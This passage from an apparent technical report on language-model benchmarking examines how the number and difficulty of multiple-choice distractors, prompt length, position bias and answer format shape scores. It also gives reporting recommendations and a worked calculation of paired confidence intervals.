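The Easy pool provides the clearest sign that a long list of options can itself lower accuracy. EXAONE scored 99.8% with four options. From that score, the elimination formula predicts 95% with 100 options and signal detection predicts 97%, but EXAONE scored 71%. It rarely chose these distractors in a short list, so their combined difficulty cannot explain the shortfall. The cause might be the length of the prompt, the unfamiliar format or the position of the correct answer.

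### Comparing the pools at the same option count

Subtracting the Full score from the Easy score at the same option count removes the effects of list length that both pools share. The difference therefore measures distractor difficulty more cleanly than the Bubble Index, which compares lists of different lengths from the same pool.

| Model | Easy minus Full, 4 options | Easy minus Full, 100 options |
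|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-preview | 1.2 points | 13.2 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.2 points | 26.4 points |
| A.X-4.0 | 8.7 points | 38.5 points |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 6.3 points | 58.8 points |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 18.6 points | 57.4 points |

These gaps fit the definition of a competence gap given at the start, whether or not they measure competence. They depend strongly on the number of options, because each extra distractor from the Full pool gives the model another chance to make a mistake. An evaluator should choose the number of options before seeing any results. Reporting a 59-point gap without saying that the lists had 100 options would badly mislead readers about the gap when the model is tested with four.

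Questions with four options provide little information about the strongest models, since Gemini-3-Pro made only about six mistakes in 30,000 Easy trials and lost about one point with the Full pool. A longer list of options makes this small difference larger and easier to detect, but it also magnifies any flaw in the pool, so the long version needs stricter checking.

Other experiments support treating the number and quality of wrong options as separate factors. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined the options of several related questions into one list and asked models to match each question with its answer. On QuALITY, a reading test, five questions with four options each produced a list of 20. As a control, the researchers kept the list at 20 but replaced every wrong option with the right answer to a question from another group.

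| Test | Ordinary items | Pooled options | Same list length, unrelated wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, mean of five models | 75.8% | 59.6% | 84.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, mean of seven models | 39.5% | 27.7% | 79.8% |

On both tests, models did better with a long list of unrelated options than with the original short one, so neither the length of the list nor the matching task can explain why pooling lowered scores. On MMMU-Pro, which combines questions with images, the control list had 30 options instead of the usual ten. The unrelated options may have stood out because they concerned other passages or images, so the high scores in the last column are not evidence of better understanding.

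Scores fell when Ivanov and Volkov added city names as options, but they kept the original distractors, while Eltahir and colleagues removed them. The two results are compatible if irrelevant options lower scores slightly and removing good distractors raises them by much more.

Pooling also gave some questions a second right answer. Three models screened 1,500 QuALITY questions, and for 7.5% of the questions, at least two models identified another option that could be correct. These questions may account for part of the loss from pooling.

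In exams for people, adding a distractor to a question often doesn't make it harder or easier. *Reducing the Number of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Questions*, a randomised study of medical students' exams, found no significant difference in difficulty between questions with two distractors and those with three. Many third distractors attract almost nobody. In *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, only 13.8% of items had three functioning distractors.

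Distractors that do compete with the key have a different effect. *CLEAR* (2026) started medical questions with one distractor and added the others one at a time, and each addition lowered accuracy. The strongest models lost about the same amount each time, while weaker ones usually lost most at the first addition. The elimination formula produces both patterns. As the number of options rises from two to three to four, accuracy falls in nearly equal steps when *e* is 0.95 (97.5%, 95.1%, 92.7%) and falls most at the first addition when *e* is 0.5 (75%, 58%, 47%).

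### Testing whether long prompts are to blame

A list of 100 sentences makes a long prompt, and models sometimes do worse on long prompts whatever they contain. The Easy version grows from an average of 262 *tokens* (the pieces of text a model processes) to 2,390, and the Full version from 285 to 3,084.

Lee and Son tested this by adding irrelevant text without changing the options. They used four kinds of padding: Korean prose about astronomy, an English version of it, rows of symbols, and a list of meaningless Korean entries. They placed each kind before or after the question, making eight conditions. The table shows how much the Korean and English prose changed scores with 100 options, using whichever placement gave the lower score.

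| Model | Easy, Korean prose | Easy, English prose | Full, Korean prose | Full, English prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-preview | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.8 | +5.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −1.1 | +1.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| A.X-4.0 | −1.3 | −1.9 | −2.5 | −4.7 |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | −9.4 | −48.2 | +0.1 | −17.2 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | −5.0 | −19.1 | +1.2 | −2.8 |

For the first three models, adding 2,000 to 2,600 tokens of prose lowered their scores by at most about five points. Adding 96 sentences from the Full pool, or about 2,800 tokens, had lowered them by between 13 and 32 points. Prompt length is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of their losses.

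HyperCLOVAX is a clear exception. Its score in the Easy setting fell 48 points with English prose but nine with the longer Korean prose, so the kind of text affected its score more than the amount. In a separate table, the paper reports a 15-point loss with English padding but doesn't state where the padding was placed. EXAONE was also sensitive to English padding in the Easy setting, the same setting in which its long-list score fell below both forecasts.

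Scores also moved for no obvious reason in the padding results. Gemini-3-Pro's Full score rose by as much as five points with irrelevant astronomy added, which should not make a spelling mistake easier to find. The paper also gives two different scores for this model in the unpadded 100-option Full test, 85.7% and 82.7%. Differences of a few points between models or settings therefore deserve little weight in these results.

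Padding a 100-option prompt shows whether lengthening an already long prompt hurts performance. Padding a four-option prompt to the length of a 100-option one tests the effect of length more directly. Lee and Son also did this, padding four-option Easy prompts to between 1,916 and 2,910 tokens. They describe performance as largely stable but give exact changes only for the 100-option lists.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, made a similar comparison by testing how well small open models retrieve a code number from a long text. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the code, Qwen2.5-1.5B found it at least 96% of the time. When statements in the same format as the evidence filled the same space, its accuracy fell below 22%. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same item, while statements that shared only the format had little effect.

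Length can still hurt in other tasks. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports losses of 14% to 85% in mathematics, question answering and coding as prompts grew, even when the added length was blank space. Liu also found that 4,096 tokens of blank space cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's MMLU score from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text cut it only to 57.5%. A padding test should therefore use several kinds of text and report the results for each separately.

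No kind of padding looks much like a list of candidate answers. A closer control would print all 100 sentences but tell the model that the mistake is in one of four numbered sentences. This would change the number of candidates while keeping the text almost the same. Lee and Son did not test this.

### Answers near the top of the list

Two of the models chose sentences near the top of long lists too often. Lee and Son measure this with *excess primacy*, the share of a model's answers that fall in the first ten positions minus the share of answer keys that do. In the Full setting with 100 options, excess primacy was 53 percentage points for HyperCLOVAX, 31 for EXAONE, and under 3 for the other models. HyperCLOVAX gave about 71% of its answers in the first 20 positions and only 2% in the last 20.

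Both models' accuracy also fell when the correct option came later in the list, by roughly 7 and 5 points for each tenth of the list. In the Easy setting, excess primacy was only 9 points for HyperCLOVAX and 2 for EXAONE.

Lee and Son conclude that the models choose by position instead of content when they become uncertain. Another explanation fits the figures about as well. A model might read down the list and choose the first sentence it cannot rule out. It would still be using the content, but with enough confusing distractors it would seldom get far down the list.

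The elimination formula covers this case too. With the values of *e* fitted to the four-option scores, it predicts the following excess primacy.

| Model | Easy, predicted | Easy, observed | Full, predicted | Full, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 6 points | 9 points | 37 points | 53 points |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 1 point | 2 points | 70 points | 31 points |

HyperCLOVAX's accuracy also roughly fits this account. The formula predicts 80% with ten Full options and 19% with 100, and the model scored 81% and 21%. EXAONE fits less well, and its low Easy score with 100 options remains unexplained.

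The saved answers could help decide between the two explanations. A model that stops at the first suspicious sentence will repeatedly choose certain confusing sentences when they appear early, while one that relies on position alone will choose certain positions, whatever sentences are there.

A model's preference for options in certain positions may differ between short and long lists. Davidson and colleagues found that Gemini 1.0 Pro had no position preference with two options but strongly favoured the last when there were three or five. Evaluators therefore need to check for position preferences at every option count they use.

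Researchers should also check where the keys fell. Gemini-3-Pro found 99% of the keys in the Easy test with 100 options, so its answers show the keys' positions almost exactly. Only 11.7% of its answers were in the first 20 places, where even shuffling would put about 20% of the keys. With 1,000 independent shuffles, a difference this large would be extremely unlikely, so the position figures may come from fewer trials. Lee and Son allow for the actual positions when they calculate excess primacy but not when they calculate accuracy. A shortage of early keys would lower the scores of models that favour the top of the list. Placing the key in each position equally often, instead of at random, avoids the problem.

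### Limits of the Easy and Full pools

The experiment covers one task in one language, and spotting a misspelling differs from knowing a fact or solving a problem. Lee and Son leave open whether the same patterns would appear elsewhere. The 30 keys also vary greatly in difficulty. EXAONE's chance-normalised accuracy with 100 Full options is 13%. The 95% interval is 12.7% to 13.6% if only the draws vary, but 4% to 23% if other incorrect sentences could have replaced these 30.

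The difficulty score measures the form of a sentence. Three-quarters of its weight comes from counts of words, smaller grammatical units and clause endings. The rest comes from constructions that people often confuse and from symbols or numerals. But a long sentence can be obviously correct, and a short one can contain a correct spelling that looks wrong. The Full pool lowered every model's score, so the formula captures something relevant. However, sorting the sentences by how often a separate model mistakes them for errors would measure confusability more directly.

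The Full pool also includes the Easy sentences. If they make up half of it, one four-option trial in eight has no harder distractor. If EXAONE also fails to dismiss Easy sentences as rarely as it does in the Easy setting, it must fail to dismiss about 27% of the harder ones to reach its overall rate of 14%. On a four-option test that used only harder sentences, its score would then be about 66% instead of 81%, and the published gap of 19 points would become 34.

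Mixing easy and hard distractors in a single pool can also obscure the effect of the hard ones. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the share of misleading passages among those a model had to search, and the drop in performance was not proportional to that share. Testing separate Easy and Hard pools, with one or two planned mixtures, would show more than comparing Easy with Full.

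Sentence length may reveal some of the keys in the Easy setting. Lee and Son made the keys from sentences in the Full pool, so some are long and complex, while all the Easy distractors come from the lower two levels. Judging by the prompt lengths, each added option averages 22 tokens in the Easy setting and 29 in the Full one. A model could choose a long sentence because it stands out among short ones, even if it missed the mistake. This would raise Easy scores and exaggerate the gap.

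The options-only test from the previous section can't detect this cue, because every item has the same stem and the options contain the whole problem. An evaluator could instead correct the mistake in each key and run the lists again. No answer would be right, so a model that still chose the corrected sentence in more than 1/*N* of trials would be responding to something other than the mistake. Drawing the keys equally from the levels used for the distractors would remove the cue.

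Finally, three spell checkers decided which sentences were correct, so a mistake that all three missed would give a question a second right answer. Such mistakes matter far more in a long list. If two of the 750 sentences in the Full pool contained a mistake, a perfect solver that chose at random between right answers would still score 99.6% with four options, but only about 87% with 100. Gemini-3-Pro scored 85.7% with 100 options. Its few errors with four options suggest that it has real weaknesses as well, but people would have to read the sentences it chose that were marked wrong to tell how much of its loss came from each cause.

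## What the gap says about competence

Suppose a model scores 95% in the easy setting and 70% in the hard one, with the same stems, keys and number of options. The 25-point gap could mean that the model cannot make the fine distinctions the hard distractors require, or that it reached its easy score by ruling out absurd options. Some of the hard items may be defective, which would lower even a perfect solver's score. Or the hard setting may test something besides the subject, such as whether the model will reject every option on the list.

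The first two explanations often apply to the same model, but they imply different things about the easy score. If the model relied on elimination, 95% overstates how many answers it knew. If it has rough knowledge but can't make fine distinctions, 95% may be a fair measure of that rough knowledge.

### Free answers as a reference point

Asking the same questions without any options helps to separate these explanations. Let *F* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly this way. If it also gets those questions right when it sees *N* options, and guesses evenly on the rest, then

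expected multiple-choice score = F + (1 − F)/N

Raman and colleagues subtract this expected score from the actual one and call the difference *exploitation*. The easy and hard settings use the same stems, so *F* and the expected score are the same for both. The gap between the settings therefore equals the difference between their exploitation values. The table applies this to the model above, with four options.

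| Free-answer accuracy | Expected score with options | Easy score minus expected | Hard score minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | +25 points | 0 points |
| 80% | 85% | +10 points | −15 points |
| 93% | 95% | 0 points | −25 points |

In the first row, the easy options helped the model reach answers it could not produce without them, and the hard score roughly matches what it knows. In the last row, the model can answer nearly everything without options but makes mistakes when it sees the hard ones. Either it is choosing wrong options over answers it could have given, or some of the options marked wrong are also correct. Experts have to decide which explanation applies.

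Raman and colleagues ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without answer options. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. One reason was that models could eliminate wrong options. Another was that they could pick the option closest to their own answer, which reasoning models did in about 23% of the cases where they were right with options and wrong without them.

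Options can also lower a model's score on well-constructed questions. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models did substantially better on HiToM, a test about what characters believe, without the answer options. When they had options, their reasoning often turned into an attempt to justify one of them. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B did worse without the options, falling from 55.7% to 51.0%.

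Another check is to have the model judge each option separately. *CultureForest* (2026) describes 5,378 questions about which behaviour suits the customs of a given country. In one version the model picks the best of four options, and in another it must correctly judge whether each of the four is appropriate. Llama-3.3-70B scored 96.0% on the first version and 31.4% on the second, while GPT-5.2 scored 92.4% and 53.3%. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because four independent judgments that are each right 85% of the time are all right only 52% of the time. But the two models also changed places, so the model that was better at picking the best option was worse at recognising unsuitable ones.

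### When the hard setting tests rejection

A study of farm photographs shows that a gap between easy and hard scores can come from something other than difficulty telling similar things apart. Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, asked eight models to name the disease, pest, species or condition in each picture. The wrong options came from the same dataset in the hard setting and from other datasets in the easy one, where a wrong option might be a disease of a different crop. Every list also included "None of the above", which was the right answer in the 30% of questions where the researchers had removed the true class.

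Seven of the eight models scored 3.2 to 7.6 points lower in the hard setting. Ranario and colleagues report accuracy separately for questions with and without the true class. The table uses these figures to split the gap between the two groups for five models in one of the study's runs.

| Model | Gap in points | From questions without the true class | From questions with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 7.4 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
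| Gemma-4-31B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 5.5 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 3.2 | 4.3 | −1.1 |

Most of the gap comes from the 30% of questions where none of the listed classes was correct. With implausible options, the models chose "None of the above" more often, which was the right answer to these questions. But they also chose it more often when the true class was listed. That lowered their easy scores on the other 70%, so the last column understates how much easier the implausible options were to tell from the correct answer. Most of the gap therefore does not measure how well models distinguish similar leaf diseases.

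Other tests confirm that plausible options are harder to reject. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports that when no listed answer was right, models chose "None of the above" on 93% to 100% of lists made of random options. When the lists used the question's own distractors, the share was 79% to 88% on HotpotQA, a question-answering set, and only 7% to 37% on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Adding "None of the above" to both kinds of list therefore doesn't make them comparable. An evaluator who wants to measure knowledge of the subject should leave it out, or compare the two kinds only on questions whose correct answer is listed and separately count how often models wrongly choose "None of the above" on them.

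### Points, error ratios and log-odds

Even a gap that does reflect knowledge is hard to compare between models. A fall from 99% to 95% and a fall from 60% to 56% are both four points, but the first multiplies the number of errors by five and the second by only 1.1. The gap is also limited for weak models, because a model that scores 30% on a four-option test can fall only five points before it reaches the level of guessing.

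The *log-odds* of a score are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. They magnify differences between scores close to 0% or close to 100%. To allow for guessing, an evaluator can convert the scores to chance-normalised accuracy before taking the log-odds. The last column shows this conversion for four options.

| Fall in accuracy | Points | Errors multiplied by | Fall in log-odds | Fall in log-odds, chance-normalised |
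|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 95% | 4 | 5.0 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| 60% to 56% | 4 | 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 30% to 26% | 4 | 1.06 | 0.20 | 1.67 |

The first and third drops in the last column are equally large, but one model makes five times as many errors and the other loses four-fifths of its accuracy above chance.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In Lee and Son's four-option spelling test, Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy fell by 1.2 points from the Easy pool to the Full pool, while A.X-4.0's fell by 8.7. Gemini-3-Pro looks much less affected by that measure, but its errors multiplied by about 60, and A.X-4.0's by only about five. The factor of 60 is unreliable because it rests on about six mistakes in the Easy setting, and six more would have halved it. Log-odds are also sensitive to a few answers at both ends of the scale, and the chance-normalised version is minus infinity at exactly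 25% on a four-option test.

Percentage points suit someone who pays to correct each mistake, since four extra errors per hundred questions cost the same whatever the model's initial error rate. Error ratios suit someone with a strict limit on errors, who may accept a 1% error rate but not 5%. Log-odds are the best of the three for comparing how much the distractors affected models of different ability.

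### Item response theory

*Item response theory*, the standard statistical treatment of test answers in education, is built on log-odds. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*. A common version, set out in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), also gives each item a slope *a*, for how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers, and a floor *c*, for the success rate of the weakest:

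P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose *c* is 0.25, *a* is 1, all items are equally difficult, and harder distractors raise every item's difficulty by 1.67. The model then predicts these changes:

| Easy setting | Hard setting | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 4 |
| 90% | 66% | 24 |
| 60% | 36% | 24 |
| 30% | 26% | 4 |

The same change in the items lowers one model's score by four points and another's by 24, so a large gap in points doesn't indicate a special weakness in a mid-range model. The model in the previous table that fell from 60% to 56% held up far better than the one that fell from 99% to 95%, though both lost four points. An equal shift also leaves the models' ranking unchanged, which fits Byun and Choi's finding that rewritten distractors barely altered the ranking on MMLU.

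*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst has to choose them. Ability estimates from separate analyses of the easy and hard settings are therefore not directly comparable. An evaluator should analyse both settings together, with one ability for each language model and two difficulties for each stem.

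The formula above treats all wrong answers alike. R. Darrell Bock's *nominal response model* of 1972 gives every option its own baseline appeal *c* and its own slope *a*, which sets how its appeal changes with ability. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, adapted it to language models. In Bock's original version, the log-odds of choosing the key are

log-odds = a_key θ + c_key − log Σ exp(a_k θ + c_k)

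where the sum runs over the distractors. The last term contains everything the distractors contribute to the item's difficulty. If they all have the same slope, replacing them with more attractive ones lowers every model's log-odds by the same amount, as in the table. If a distractor appeals mainly to models with partial knowledge, those models will show larger gaps. Fei and colleagues give an example from ARC in which the key is "the Sun" and "Saturn" attracts models that know part of the answer.

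They fitted their version to the answers of 189 models on 14 benchmarks. On average, knowing which wrong option a model preferred doubled the information an item gave about the model's ability. Ability estimates based only on wrong answers also ranked models much as the full data did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. A model's wrong answers in a hard setting can therefore help show whether it was close to the right answer or guessing. These results come from models that answered without writing out their reasoning, and the method assumes a single underlying ability.

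That assumption can fail. *BenchMIRT*, from the research institute Ai2, analyzed 100 models on 16 benchmarks and found two main abilities behind the scores, safety and general reasoning. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked general reasoning more than safety. Hard distractors could also test a second ability, such as noticing a one-word difference between long options. In a statistical model with a single ability, that would appear as extra difficulty in the subject.

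### How people do on the same options

Human scores help show whether a gap is specific to models. In *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions*, Olvera, Stamatiadis and colleagues (2026) played five-to-ten-second recordings of everyday activities, such as sweeping a floor, and asked which of four labels fitted. In the easiest condition, the recordings were typical of their activity and the wrong labels named activities that sound very different. In the hardest, the recordings were unusual and the wrong labels named activities that sound similar. Four people answered 301 of the items.

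| | Easiest condition | Hardest condition | Loss of accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model | 32.0% | 27.5% | 64% |
| Best model score | 78.0% | 50.0% | 53% |
| Average person | 86.4% | 58.0% | 46% |
| Majority vote of the people | 96.5% | 69.4% | 38% |

The average model lost 4.5 points and the average person 28.4, but the model's smaller gap is not evidence of robustness. The model started close to chance, and the 4.5 points were nearly two-thirds of its margin above chance.

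From the easiest condition to the hardest, the best model score fell by 28 points, almost exactly as much as the average person's. It was about eight points below the average person's score in both conditions, so the hardest condition does not reveal a weakness specific to the best models. This comparison slightly favors the models, because the top score in each condition can come from a different model.

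The people also agreed less on the hard items. Fleiss' kappa fell from 0.80 to 0.58, and even their majority vote missed 31% of the labels. Some of those recordings may not contain enough sound to identify the activity, so 69.4% is a better reference for the models than 100%. The activities that were hard for people only partly matched those that were hard for models. The rank correlation between the two difficulty orderings was 0.57 in the hardest condition, and only one activity was among the five hardest for both.

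The recordings changed along with the distractors, so the distractors do not account for the whole fall. Olvera and colleagues also tested models, but not people, with only one of the two changed at a time. Proprietary frontier models did worse with similar distractors and typical recordings than with dissimilar distractors and unusual recordings, so the choice of distractors affected them more than the choice of recordings.

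Distractors that fool people can be easy for models to reject. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) includes an exam question with a distractor that many students chose but to which Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, gave almost no probability. Exam statistics are therefore a poor guide to which distractors will make a test hard for models.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

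Even with harder wrong options, multiple choice does not test whether a model can produce an answer itself. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied *pruning*, which removes some of a model's weights to reduce the computing resources it needs. They tested Qwen3-8B before and after pruning on questions in several languages, asking each question both with four options and without any. They counted the questions that the original model answered correctly in both formats but the pruned model answered correctly only with options.

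To check whether weak distractors explained this group, they replaced them with the answers most similar to the key in spelling.

| | Standard distractors | Harder distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before pruning | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy after pruning | 86.8% | 82.1% |
| Questions the pruned model could only recognise | 27.2% | 26.5% |

The harder distractors raised the original model's error rate by half, but the share of answers that the pruned model could recognise but not produce hardly changed. The test covers only difficulty that comes from similar spelling, and answers spelled alike may differ widely in meaning. Distractors close in meaning to the correct answer might have reduced the share more.

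Including the correct option in the prompt seems to help. Accuracy on written answers was 46.9% with no options in the prompt, 42.2% with only the three distractors, and 75.8% with all four options. The pruned model had often kept the right answer but ranked it slightly too low. On questions it got right only in multiple-choice form, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the possible next tokens.

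Strict grading may exaggerate the difference. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the models were asked when the Azores were discovered. The original model replied "Around 1427" and the pruned model replied "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues count the second reply as wrong, although it is true and only less precise.

A finding about distractors may also disappear when questions have no answer options. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, tested how well Llama-3.1-8B answers from a saved reading of a text. The distractors had three intended levels of similarity: facts about people or projects that are easy to mix up, facts of the same type about clearly different people or projects, and unrelated facts. The first two levels did not differ significantly in difficulty, while unrelated facts made the questions 18 to 47 points easier. The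 three levels therefore worked as two, though the first two may still differ by a few points.

With multiple choice, similar distractors lowered accuracy more on questions that required combining two facts than on questions that required one. The extra drop was 14.1 points, above the 10-point threshold Shepard had set in advance. With free answers, the difference was −5.0 points. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in choosing from a list, although a multiple-choice test alone would have suggested that similar facts make it especially hard to combine information. Shepard also found that changing only the answer format could shift accuracy by 64 points.

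### Replacing the options altogether

Free answers used to be hard to grade because the same answer can take many forms. Chandak and colleagues propose *answer matching*, in which a second model is given the question, the free answer and the reference answer, and checks only whether the two answers match. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they compared several methods with rule-based grading of the free answers. They used Scott's pi, which has the same scale as kappa, to measure agreement.

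| Method | Agreement with rule-based grading |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Large model grading without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Small model matching with the reference answer | 0.97 |

Most of the disagreement in the multiple-choice row came from questions the model got right with options and wrong without them. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, where people graded the answers, the grades from matching by recent models agreed with a human grader's about as well as a second human's did.

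On GPQA Diamond, 2025 models scored more than 20 points lower when they had to write their own answers instead of choosing from options, and the best model scored about 60% this way. Guessing could explain about 10 points of that model's loss. The result shows that a benchmark can regain room for improvement without new distractors, but not how far the models that now score above 93% would fall.

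Answer matching also cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options. Its main limit is that many questions make sense only with their options, as in "Which of the following is true?", and others have several right answers. Removing these cut the datasets by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could raise its score by giving the matcher vague answers or several answers at once.

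### Choosing the setting that fits the use

The hard setting resembles real use when the user is choosing between similar alternatives. A grower with a sick tomato plant wants to know which tomato disease it has, so Ranario and colleagues' same-crop distractors are more realistic than wheat diseases. But the grower will usually ask an open question, and accuracy with hard options does not predict accuracy on open questions very well. Averaged over models, accuracy at identifying species was 50.0% with distant distractors, 40.0% with close ones and 14.6% with free answers. For judging quality and ripeness, it was 37.1% with distant distractors and 39.5% with free answers, since words such as "ripe" come up naturally in a description.

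Distractors selected because models fall for them make a test even less like real use. They may represent mistakes that seldom matter in practice, so a model's score on them is the result of a stress test rather than an estimate of its everyday accuracy.

Some tasks have easy wrong options. A program that sorts customers' messages into billing, delivery and returns needs to tell three very different categories apart, and a test with near-identical categories would understate how well it works. Elimination can also be the skill that matters, as when doctors diagnose by exclusion. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) describes a scoring rule that asks models to list the options they think are wrong. Models get credit for each wrong option they list, but none if they also list the correct answer. Switching from ordinary accuracy to this rule changed the ranking of 31 models more than rewording the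 prompt did.

Easy distractors are also better for measuring weak models. In Olvera and colleagues' easiest condition, frontier and reasoning models averaged about 60% and other open models about 41%. In the hardest condition, all the groups scored close to chance and the differences between them mostly disappeared.

The easy setting is enough to show that a model falls below a minimum standard, but a claim of mastery needs the hard setting. If a model chooses Cairo over Canberra as the capital of Australia, that is strong evidence that it doesn't know the answer, but avoiding Cairo is only weak evidence that it does. Repeatedly choosing Canberra over Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane is good evidence of knowledge, provided that the options contain no cue to the answer.

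## Reporting results across difficulty settings

A reader cannot tell from a model's score of 71% on a four-option test whether the model lacks the knowledge, the distractors were unusually close to the correct answers, or some of the answers marked correct were wrong. The score is easier to interpret when the report also gives the model's score on the same questions with easier distractors and explains how the evaluator made and checked both sets of options.

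### What to include

| What to report | What readers may get wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Both scores, on the same stems and keys | They blame the distractors for a difference between two sets of questions |
| Number of options and the chance score | They take 30% for partial knowledge when guessing gives 25% |
| The source of the distractors, including any model that wrote or filtered them | They overlook a penalty against the filtering model and its relatives |
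| Options-only accuracy in each setting | They take the loss of a cue for a lack of knowledge |
| Expert scores and agreement in each setting | They take a difficulty that people share for a weakness of the model |
| Share of defective items in each setting, and how reviewers looked for them | They count right answers as mistakes |
| Intervals for both scores and for the gap | They take noise for a difference |
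| Results for each item | They have to trust totals that they cannot recalculate |

The record of distractors should include those that reviewers rejected. *TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark of questions about time-series data, is a useful example. A language model checks for faulty options, such as a distractor that contains the right answer or repeats it without its unit. The benchmark then uses regenerated options but keeps the originals for auditors. It also reports a multiple-choice score and two free-answer scores for every model.

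Evaluators should also show that the hard setting is hard for models, because a question labeled hard can be easy for them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimated how difficult each GPQA Diamond question was for 22 language models. According to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels.

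For each item, evaluators should report which option the model chose in each setting and run, and the order in which the options appeared. If the test is private, they can publish an identifier in place of each question's text. Readers can then recalculate the scores without items they distrust, and see which distractors no model picks.

Even a short summary of item results can show what an average score leaves out. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) lists the share of trivial and broken questions for each topic and question type, and measures how well the questions separate strong models from weak ones. Models averaged 99% on one group of 29 recall questions, 90% of which were trivial. They averaged 86% on a group of 31 applied questions, 48% of which were trivial.

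### Why one average is not enough

A model that scores 96% in the easy setting and 71% in the hard one has the same average, 83.5%, as a model that scores 84% and 83%. Harder distractors lower the first model's score by 25 points and the second's by only one, so someone choosing between them would want to see the score for each setting.

An average also depends on the proportion of easy and hard items in the test, and changing that proportion can reverse the ranking of two models even if their accuracy on each kind of item stays the same. Suppose one model scores 96% on easy items and 71% on hard ones, and another scores 88% and 80%. With equal numbers of easy and hard items, the second model leads by 84.0% to 83.5%. With three easy items for every hard one, the first leads by 89.8% to 86.0%.

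The same problem arises whenever a score combines unlike items. NIST reports that a group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one about small tables of data and one about logical validity. Compared with the logical validity questions, the models were more consistent when they repeated a single table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. Ai2 found a similar problem in WildJailbreak, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that a model should not refuse. Success on the harmful requests mainly tracked safety, while success on the harmless ones mainly tracked general reasoning.

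Leaderboard operators still need one score to rank models by. They can choose the easy or hard setting before seeing any results, name it in the column heading and print the other score beside it.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 400 stems in both settings, with four options each time and the key in the same position.

| | Right in the hard setting | Wrong in the hard setting | Total |
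|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the easy setting | 280 | 104 | 384 |
| Wrong in the easy setting | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 284 | 116 | 400 |

The model scores 384/400 (96%) in the easy setting and 284/400 (71%) in the hard one. After the adjustment for guessing described earlier, the scores are 0.95 and 0.61.

The gap depends only on the stems where the result changed. Let *b* be the number that the model got right only in the easy setting, *c* the number it got right only in the hard setting, and *n* the number of stems. Then

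gap = (b − c) / n = (104 − 4) / 400 = 0.25

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(108 − 25) / 400 = 0.0228

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. That is 25 ± 4.5 points, or about 20.5 to 29.5.

Treating the two scores as independent would give nearly the same interval, 20.2 to 29.8, because the model made too few mistakes in the easy setting for the two sets of mistakes to overlap much. Pairing narrows the interval more when most of the mistakes are on the same items. Suppose a second model scores 74% on the hard items, answering 32 correctly that the first model misses and missing 20 that the first model gets right. The standard error of the three-point difference is 1.8 points with the paired formula and 3.2 points without it.

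If the evaluator runs each item several times, they subtract each stem's average hard score from its average easy score. The gap is the mean of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of stems. To compare two models' gaps, the evaluator subtracts one model's difference from the other's on each stem, then calculates the mean and standard error of the results in the same way.

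The interval is calculated as if the 400 stems were a sample from a larger pool of similar questions. NIST calls performance on that pool *generalized accuracy* and performance on the fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy*. An interval for benchmark accuracy would be narrower and would reflect how much the model's answers vary between runs.

The interval would be too narrow if the stems came in related groups. For example, if there were 100 groups of four and the differences within a group had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would be 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as large, and the interval would widen to about 19.4 to 30.6. The interval also doesn't account for the chance that another set of hard distractors would have been easier or harder. An evaluator can measure that variation only by drawing or writing more than one set.

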